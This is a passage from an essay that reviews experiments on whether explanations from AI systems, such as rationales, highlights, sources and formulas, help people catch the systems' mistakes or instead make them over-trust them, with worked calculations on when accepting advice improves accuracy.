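The sheet may also include only evidence that supports the repair. It could list the car's dim headlights and slow start, which are real and fit a failing alternator, but omit that a worn-out battery could also explain them and would cost much less to replace.

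An explanation may also give people a false feeling of understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how something works in far more detail than they do, and often notice only when they try to explain it. For example, a driver may nod at an explanation about voltage, then get stuck that evening when his wife asks why the battery can't be to blame.

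In the medical AI experiments by Cadario and colleagues, people had a stronger illusion of understanding a dermatologist than an algorithm. A chatbot's rationale reads much like a dermatologist's, so it could create the same illusion about an AI, although those experiments did not test chatbots.

Reducing one of these effects may make another worse. If the sheet also gave the case for a new battery, its argument would be fairer, but the driver might feel even surer that he understands his car.

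### When accepting more is an improvement

One reply is that accepting more advice is good if the advice is usually right. If an explanation persuades a doctor who is right about 70% of moles to follow a program that is right about 80% of them, her patients benefit, even if she has learned nothing about moles or the program.

Suppose she has seen the program's bare answers and made up her mind, and is right a share *t* of the time. An explanation then persuades her to adopt the program's answer in a share *k* of the cases where they still disagree, no matter who is right. She gains a case whenever only the program was right and loses one whenever only she was. If the program's accuracy is *s*, her accuracy changes by

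*k* × (*s* − *t*).

With *t* at 70% and *k* at one half, she gains 5 points if the program is right 80% of the time, gains nothing at 70%, and loses 5 points at 60%. The content of the explanation doesn't affect these results, so a sign reading "Trust the program" would have the same effect if it persuaded her as often.

When a system is more accurate than its users, a rise in their scores does not show that an explanation improved their judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many wrong answers people accept, or by using a system that is no more accurate than its users. They can also compare a real explanation with one that gives no information.

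### Excusing a machine's mistakes

Dzindolet and colleagues found that students disregarded useful automated aids, and later tested whether an explanation would change this. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three studies at Cameron University. Students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid, much simpler than current AI, also indicated whether a soldier was present.

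The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew why trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

Hearing about a system's weaknesses can make people trust it more. Suppose the students learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a dark bush for a soldier (an invented example). They can now attribute a false alarm to a harmless cause, so they no longer take it as a sign that the aid is useless. This stops them from rejecting sound advice over a few mistakes if the aid is good, but it gives them an excuse for every error if the aid is bad.

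The same information could help them catch errors if they used it differently. Whenever the aid reported a soldier, they could look for a dark bush in that part of the slide and doubt the answer more if they found one. A vaguer explanation, such as "poor light can confuse the aid", would be little help in choosing which answers to doubt because it might apply to nearly every slide.

The reply about accurate systems applies to only part of this result. Relying more on the aid was an improvement for students who had been rejecting it when it was reliable, but the explanation also increased reliance where it was unwarranted.

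### Reasons with no information in them

The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues approached 120 people who were about to use a library's photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason. If the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, even though it added no information to the request.

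A reason like that is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether such explanations also work for software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The mother liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if it made little difference to the result. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

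Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the algorithm used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs, and saw how certain the recommendation was.

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
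| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading sentences that revealed nothing about it. This resembles the driver's false feeling of understanding, although Eiband and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain the algorithm and then rate their understanding again.

Although the groups were small, the gap in trust between the people with no explanation and those with an empty one is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in salads is less convincing, because a difference of four or more between two groups of ten would turn up about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect. The difference between eight and six in the second row means very little. All the participants had a background in IT, so they may not have reacted as other people would.

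One of the empty explanations gave no reason for the recommendation but did include a claim about how good it was. The wording was that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to this claim and not to the word "because".

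The experiment shows that trust can rise without any new information to justify it. It doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody can say whether the salad was the wrong choice. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers should routinely compare real explanations with empty ones, since comparing real explanations with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

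Bad explanations can also make people trust a system less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used a program that classified images and explained each answer. People significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some participants saw an AI's predictions with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. This group was less likely to follow the AI than the group that saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

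People in these two experiments could compare the explanation with their own judgment. Anyone can see that something is wrong when a program labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the lawn, and most people have opinions about songs. The users of the nutrition app had no independent idea of how it chose a lunch. An explanation may reduce people's trust if it conflicts with what they can see for themselves, while an empty one gives them nothing to object to.

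### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In apartment-price experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes. This result concerns apartments that the model overpriced, so the model's usual accuracy does not justify deferring to it in these cases.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to read. If they were right, none of the three effects on the driver is needed to explain this result, and an explanation can be honest, complete and easy to understand but still lead people to miss errors.

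Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, addressed the reply about accurate systems more directly. They noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both unaided people and people working with it. In the formula above, *s* was greater than *t*, so those studies would have found a benefit even if the explanations had taught people nothing.

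Bansal and colleagues aimed for what they call complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. A radiologist and a program, for example, could achieve this if each caught the other's mistakes. The researchers therefore chose an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They used three datasets and gave some participants explanations with the AI's recommendations.

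People performed better when working with the AI, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

That fits the formula quite well. When *s* and *t* are close, persuading people to switch regardless of who is right hardly changes their scores. It does replace some errors of under-reliance with errors of over-reliance, which can matter a great deal if one kind is more dangerous. If the AI had been much better than the people in these experiments, the same explanations might have helped them, but the gain would have come from deferring to it more often. A higher stated accuracy might have had the same effect without any explanation.

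### Rationales and rejected proposals

The explanations in these older experiments were mostly formulas, highlights and stock phrases. A chatbot can write a new argument for every answer, and the argument is usually fluent even when the answer is wrong. Researchers from Harvard, the University of Washington and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested such arguments on people making real decisions.

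In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs yearly contests for social ventures with up to $1 million in funding. They recruited 228 people to decide which of 48 proposals from its 2024 health equity contest should go through to the next round. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal, and some also read its rationale. Each person worked under two of the three conditions. GPT-4 was an OpenAI model much weaker than those of 2026.

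Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without AI help. The rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who had read a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who had not.

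A screener can check the application to see whether a team has tested its device, but originality is a matter of judgement, and a confident paragraph about it may be hard to resist when there is nothing to check it against. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal also overruled it more often, especially when they were given a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them something specific to check, but people who already disagreed with the AI may have looked harder for a reason to overrule it.

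The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners. Lane and colleagues counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, and a sponsor may not know much about medical devices. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of medical scans, in which the most experienced doctors resisted wrong suggestions best.

To test whether higher acceptance led to better choices, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with more thorough expert evaluations. In a second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), they found that screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. They also saw signs that rationales led screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

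The newest version of the research is more critical of rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The research also found that rationales substantially increased false negatives, proposals that the screeners rejected but the experts would have kept. The researchers attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal, and so overruling fewer of the AI's mistakes. They call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

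Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time when they could not see it and about 75% of the time when they could, with or without a rationale. Rationales hardly changed the overall rate of agreement but did change which recommendations people followed, so a manager who monitored only the overall rate would have missed this effect.

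The finding that rationales did not improve on bare recommendations appears in both later versions, so it seems fairly solid. The size of the harm is less certain, partly because the benchmark was the opinion of four experts, who can be wrong about which inventions will succeed. If they were too generous, some of the "wrongful" rejections were correct.

Whether the extra rejections did harm also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Okoone reports that rationales also reduced false positives, the weak proposals that screeners let through. In a first round, a weak proposal takes later reviewers a few hours, while a good one that the screeners reject is probably gone for good. In fraud detection, a wrongly flagged payment may require only a phone call, and the researchers suggest that rationales which make people more cautious could be useful there.

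### Do better arguments do more harm?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive an AI's rationales were. People were about as accurate with the AI's prediction alone as with any of the rationales, although more persuasive rationales should have stronger effects if rationales work by arguing for an answer.

However, the more persuasive rationales may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is still useful because the ability to tell right advice from wrong doesn't depend on how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts 95% of both right and wrong answers shows no judgement, but with a very accurate AI she can score higher than someone who shows some judgement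 by accepting 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

Rationales can also make people more confident in an answer without making them more accurate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues found this effect with visual puzzles.

A study of skin disease by Xu and colleagues suggests roughly how accurate an AI has to be before persuasive rationales are beneficial. The study, published on August 4, 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw medical images with an AI's prediction and could get four kinds of help: a confidence level with no explanation, similar images, a heat map, or a rationale in plain language (MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

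The company blog OwnYourAI reports that rationales raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger than those of any other kind of help. Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians, whatever explanation came with them.

If those figures are percentage points compared with people working alone, lay people benefit on average when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would gain about 6.5 points. Many people with a rash and no doctor nearby would therefore be better off with a persuasive and fairly accurate AI than with nothing.

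Explanations can help people on average while harming some of them. An AI might be right about 90% of common rashes but only 40% of rare diseases, and a patient doesn't know in advance which kind she has. The rationale for a wrong answer will probably sound as good as the one for a right answer, so it would make the AI more persuasive to a patient with a rare disease, who should ignore it. Deciding whether to add a rationale also requires knowing how people do with the prediction alone, which might provide most of the benefit with less of the harm.

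### Explaining a lost court case

Sometimes the person who reads an explanation is affected by the decision rather than making it. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes how researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third got no explanation.

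People who got an explanation were more confident that the process was reliable, rating it 4.22 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.82 for people without one. Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

After the explanations, people's confidence was just above the middle of the scale, their emotional trust stayed below it, and they still leaned towards appealing. They were also only imagining a court case. A real appeal costs money and takes months, but someone who has actually lost custody of a child may be much harder to reassure.

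According to the researchers, explanations built trust mainly because people felt the process was fair. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to want this, because people who feel a court has listened to them may find it easier to accept a correct ruling and get on with their lives, and pointless appeals waste everyone's time and money.

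But appeals also correct mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and 80% of appeals against wrong rulings succeed. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal. A reassuring explanation lowers this to 45%, whether the ruling was right or wrong. An explanation that helps people spot errors lowers it to 30% among those who rightly lost, but raises it to 80% among those who wrongly lost.

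| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 540 | 405 | 270 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| Wrong rulings corrected | 48 | 36 | 64 |

The reassuring explanation prevents 135 pointless appeals but leaves 12 more people with a wrong ruling. The explanation that exposes errors prevents twice as many pointless appeals and also helps correct more mistakes. Both reduce the total number of appeals, and a survey would probably find that trust has risen in both cases. A court that looked only at the number of appeals and the level of trust could not tell which kind of explanation it was giving.

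The Dublin study can't settle this either, because the ruling was imaginary and participants had no facts of their own to compare it with. A real litigant who reads that the AI relied on a missed payment in March may know that she paid in February and have the receipt. To catch the error, she needs an explanation of her own case. A general description of how the AI works could reassure her but would not mention the payment. In the study, both kinds of explanation lowered participants' intention to appeal by about the same amount.

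If respect explains most of the effect, a polite letter with an empty explanation might work nearly as well as one with a real explanation. The researchers could test this by adding a group that receives the empty explanation. They could also give some rulings a mistake that an attentive reader could find. If people with a real explanation appealed more often against the flawed rulings and less often against the others, the court would be right to welcome the fall in appeals.

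## When an explanation reduces over-trust

In some experiments, people who got an explanation accepted fewer of a system's wrong answers than people who got none, as step 5 of the claim predicts. Most of the explanations that reduced over-trust let people spot mistakes quickly and easily.

### Accept, check or do it alone

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task herself. Accepting the answer takes no effort, but it means accepting any mistakes in it. Checking it or doing the task herself takes effort, which she weighs against how much a right answer matters to her.

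On this account, explanations often failed in earlier experiments because using them took about as much work as doing the task. To answer a reading-comprehension question, a person has to read the passage, and reading an AI's argument about the passage can take just as long. In another experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation broke the meal into ingredients. Estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is no easier than estimating the total.

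The calculations about the doctor and her moles left out the effort of checking, which this invented example includes. A woman earns money by solving mazes, with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. She always gets a maze right when she solves it herself. If she checks the AI's route, she always notices any mistake and then solves the maze herself. A right answer is worth as much to her as ten minutes of her time.

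A small maze takes her half a minute to solve. Checking the AI's route takes 15 seconds if it is drawn on the maze and half a minute if it is written out as directions. A large maze takes her five minutes to solve, and checking the route takes half a minute if it is drawn and three minutes if it is written. The table shows what each choice is worth to her on average, in minutes, after subtracting her effort.

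| | Accept | Solve it alone | Check a drawn route | Check written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 8 | 9.5 | 9.65 | 9.4 |
| Large maze | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Large maze, right answer worth 30 minutes | 24 | 25 | 28.5 | 26 |

When a person solves a small maze with an AI's help, seeing the AI's route drawn on the maze makes little difference, because she would solve it herself anyway. In a large maze, she checks the AI's answer if the route is drawn, but accepts it without checking if she has only written directions or no explanation. When a right answer is worth three times as much, she never accepts the AI's answer without checking.

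If *V* is the value of a right answer, *s* the AI's accuracy, *d* the effort of doing the task and *c* the effort of checking, then checking beats accepting when

*c* < (1 − *s*) × (*V* − *d*).

For the large maze with the lower reward, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would have to take less than six seconds to be worthwhile. So the more accurate a system gets, the less effort people will think an explanation is worth, even though each mistake does as much harm as before.

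### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route always went through a wall. Participants first practised with the AI and found out when it had made mistakes.

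The first study varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, over-reliance was much higher in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). Drawing the route made no clear difference in either size. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes, so the account's prediction was wrong, or at least they had misjudged how hard a maze had to be for the route to help. In large mazes (50 by 50), the drawn route reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often.

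The second study compared the drawn route with a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. In the fourth, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. The paper reports the effects as estimates from a statistical model, apparently on the log-odds scale. If so, the table shows what each effect would mean for someone who otherwise accepted half of the AI's wrong answers.

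| Change | Size of maze | Wrong answers accepted, instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of no explanation (study 1) | Large | 15% |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation (study 4) | Large | 8% |
| Drawn route instead of written directions (study 2) | Medium | 16% |
| Drawn route instead of written directions (study 2) | Large | 16% |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent (study 4) | Large | 28% |

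People given written directions relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the drawn route, so having the information was not enough to reduce over-reliance. Unlike some explanations that persuade people without informing them, the directions didn't increase over-reliance either, perhaps because a list of turns is too dull to persuade anyone.

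Money has a larger effect in the maze task than in the film-trivia experiments, where people who could win or lose 10 cents still copied many wrong answers. Those people had no good way to check the chatbot's answers. In a maze, anyone willing to spend the time can find the exit, so a higher reward gives people a reason to look for it themselves.

In the third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. For 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people don't follow an AI when they know it is wrong. But the explanation is a strange one, because a real program that could detect where its route crossed a wall would have no reason to suggest that exit.

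The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for a maze with only a suggested exit, or fewer credits for one that also came with an explanation. The offer for the maze with an explanation started at 50 credits, rose when a person turned it down and fell when they took it, until the two options appealed to them about equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes, but people evidently noticed which explanations saved them work.

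These conditions are favourable for an explanation because every wrong answer came with a flaw that people could see without special knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems' explanations are less perfect, and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which would have made them more willing to check.

### Hard work and hard choices

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI model suggested a profession. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

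The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the model got wrong. They measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without AI. If a share *a* of people choose the most popular profession, the difficulty is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the model's mistakes less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights seemed to make people agree with mistakes slightly more often. The researchers estimate that the effect reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where only 60% of people choose the same profession unaided.

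The evidence for this pattern is not especially strong. The effect changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with the model (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared people's answers with and without AI, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of AI help in any group.

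If the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict the maze studies, because "hard" means something different for mazes and biographies. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large maze takes more effort but still has one clear solution. A route that goes through a wall is wrong whatever the size of the maze. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one answer seems plausible. To invent an example, someone who "lectures on anxiety and sees patients" could be a professor or a psychologist, and highlighting "lectures" doesn't settle which.

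The easy cases also differ. People rarely accepted wrong answers in small mazes even without an explanation, so an explanation could do little to reduce over-trust. In the easy biographies, some people still accepted the model's wrong answers. They earned a penny for each right answer and may have been skimming. If so, a highlight on an irrelevant word could have made them look again, but the experiment did not test this.

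Both sets of results fit the idea that an explanation helps people who would recognise the right answer but have not worked it out. It does little for people who have already found the answer, or who could not tell a right answer from a wrong one however long they looked.

### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the ideal case to a well-known type of computer science problem, such as colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Finding a solution can take extremely long, but checking one is quick because a person only has to look at each border once.

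Most explanations of AI describe how the program reached its answer but don't show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led to that classification. The highlights look convincing because the reviewer did praise the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. In contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born and the program highlights "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format doesn't determine whether an explanation helps.

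An explanation of a program's reasoning can occasionally expose a mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because programs usually make mistakes for believable reasons. A program can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a doctor who rejects the answer because of it under-relies on the program.

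An explanation can therefore be useful for a single decision without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. If a program outputs 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer, however the program found it.

Fok and Weld also show that an AI's answers are useful even when most are wrong, if people can verify them. They imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that let people tell for certain when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own could accept the correct answers and sort the other images herself, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy. Someone who is right half the time would reach 55%.

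To support their argument, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people using the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| Did people with AI beat both? | Explanation allowed verification | Explanation did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Yes, but they also did so without explanations | 0 | 3 |
| No | 0 | 21 |

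The split may be cleaner than the evidence justifies, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew how each experiment had turned out. The table also gives small experiments the same weight as large ones. It includes the maze studies among its five successes, although the written directions in those studies also allowed verification in principle and didn't help. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that the effort it takes is important, which makes their theory more plausible but also harder to refute.

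Medical images are a difficult case for explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. A highlighted patch shows a surgeon which part of the scan influenced the prediction, but she still has to decide whether it is a tumour.

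### Visual puzzles and law school questions

A chatbot's rationale may let people verify some answers but not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales on two kinds of problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which people work out which shape completes a pattern.

In one experiment, 27 students each answered a puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a rationale. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

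The researchers then gave 100 other students ten puzzles each, with help from an AI that was right on six. One group of 20 saw rationales, and another saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer. When the AI was wrong, people with rationales found the right answer 16.2% of the time (about 13 out of 80), and people with probabilities did so 37.5% of the time (about 30 out of 80).

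This is weaker evidence against rationales than it looks, because the differences between the four kinds of AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also got their answers from different AI models, so the mistakes shown to one group may have been easier to notice. Overall accuracy in the four groups with AI ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. All four did far better than the group without AI, which was right 24.6% of the time.

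Rationales worked much better on the second kind of problem, logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

| Help from the AI | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
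| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's rationales was more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%. That group scored 24 points higher than the group that saw only the AI's answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Persuasion alone can't explain this, because if the rationales had only made people agree more, people would have corrected fewer mistakes.

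The evidence that people corrected more mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they scored higher. The paper reports identical test results for both measures, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Each group had only 20 students, and even those who saw rationales left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Rationales may work better for the LSAT because its problems are arguments in words, so a reader can compare the rationale with the question sentence by sentence. To check a rationale about a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate "the inner shape rotates clockwise" back into shapes, much as people had to trace written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they point out that the model and the quality of the rationales also differed between the experiments.

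The expert explanations came from the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations had made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The better result with newer rationales suggests that findings about one kind of explanation may not hold for another, but it doesn't show that rationales now generally work. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on more than one kind of input. Natural-language explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't significantly change how often people overruled wrong advice (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without).

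### Sources and contradictions

People can check the answer to a factual question by looking it up. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources encourage this. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had used chatbots from 2024 to prepare answers in advance, and presented them as coming from an AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

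| Answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased acceptance of both. Adding sources without explanations increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as an aid to verification should.

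Which version is best depends on how often the AI is right. Showing an explanation alongside the sources raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when the AI is wrong. If those figures held for other questions, the explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A company with a fairly accurate chatbot could have good reason to provide both sources and explanations, even though its users would accept more of the chatbot's mistakes.

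Participants clicked on at least one link only 22 to 28% of the time. Some said links made an answer more credible, and others said they grew suspicious when an answer had none. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might reassure people just as well if few people click on them, so sources can also become empty explanations.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People relied on these wrong answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. This is weak evidence about contradictions in general, because there were only three and the researchers didn't add them on purpose. But it fits the theory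 of verification well, since the explanation about Brazil gave readers the two numbers they needed to see that the answer was wrong.

This reduction in over-trust depends on the explanation revealing the AI's mistake. A model that produced more consistent explanations for its wrong answers would give readers fewer clues that those answers were wrong.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another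 saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This differs greatly from the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The effort needed to check claims is an obvious reason, although the task was also different. In trial runs, people had been so interested in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make them pay attention to the AI.

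| | Explained its certainty | Explained its verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they led fewer people to open all the evidence. Some participants evidently treated the explanation as a summary and skipped the original evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but it could if the summary left out something important.

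Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI successfully. The experiment can't establish this, because every participant had access to the evidence. When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants used it only about a third of the time, but they had the easy alternative of saying that more research was needed, without having to do it. A journalist with a deadline would find that option much less attractive.

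Participants said they wished they knew where the documents came from. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, and presumably would have done the same with invented ones. Showing evidence makes verification easier only if people can tell good evidence from bad.

### Car prices and opposing effects

An explanation could help people notice an AI's mistakes but also make them trust it more, and the two effects could partly cancel out. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for this among 200 people who judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone saw an AI's advice on 12 cars, and about half the participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to its estimate. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

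The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also asked them how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought the AI was, and how responsible they thought it was for the result. People who felt they understood the AI better also thought it more competent and more responsible, and people with those beliefs gave up more right answers. After accounting for both beliefs, however, the researchers found that people who felt they understood the AI better gave up fewer right answers.

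In the researchers' statistical model, the helpful effect is −0.255. The harmful effects are 0.211 through competence and 0.217 through responsibility, which leaves a net harmful effect of 0.173. The researchers found no clear effects of this kind on how often people replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one.

The responsibility result illustrates that someone can stop checking a system without overestimating it. Similarly, in the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors.

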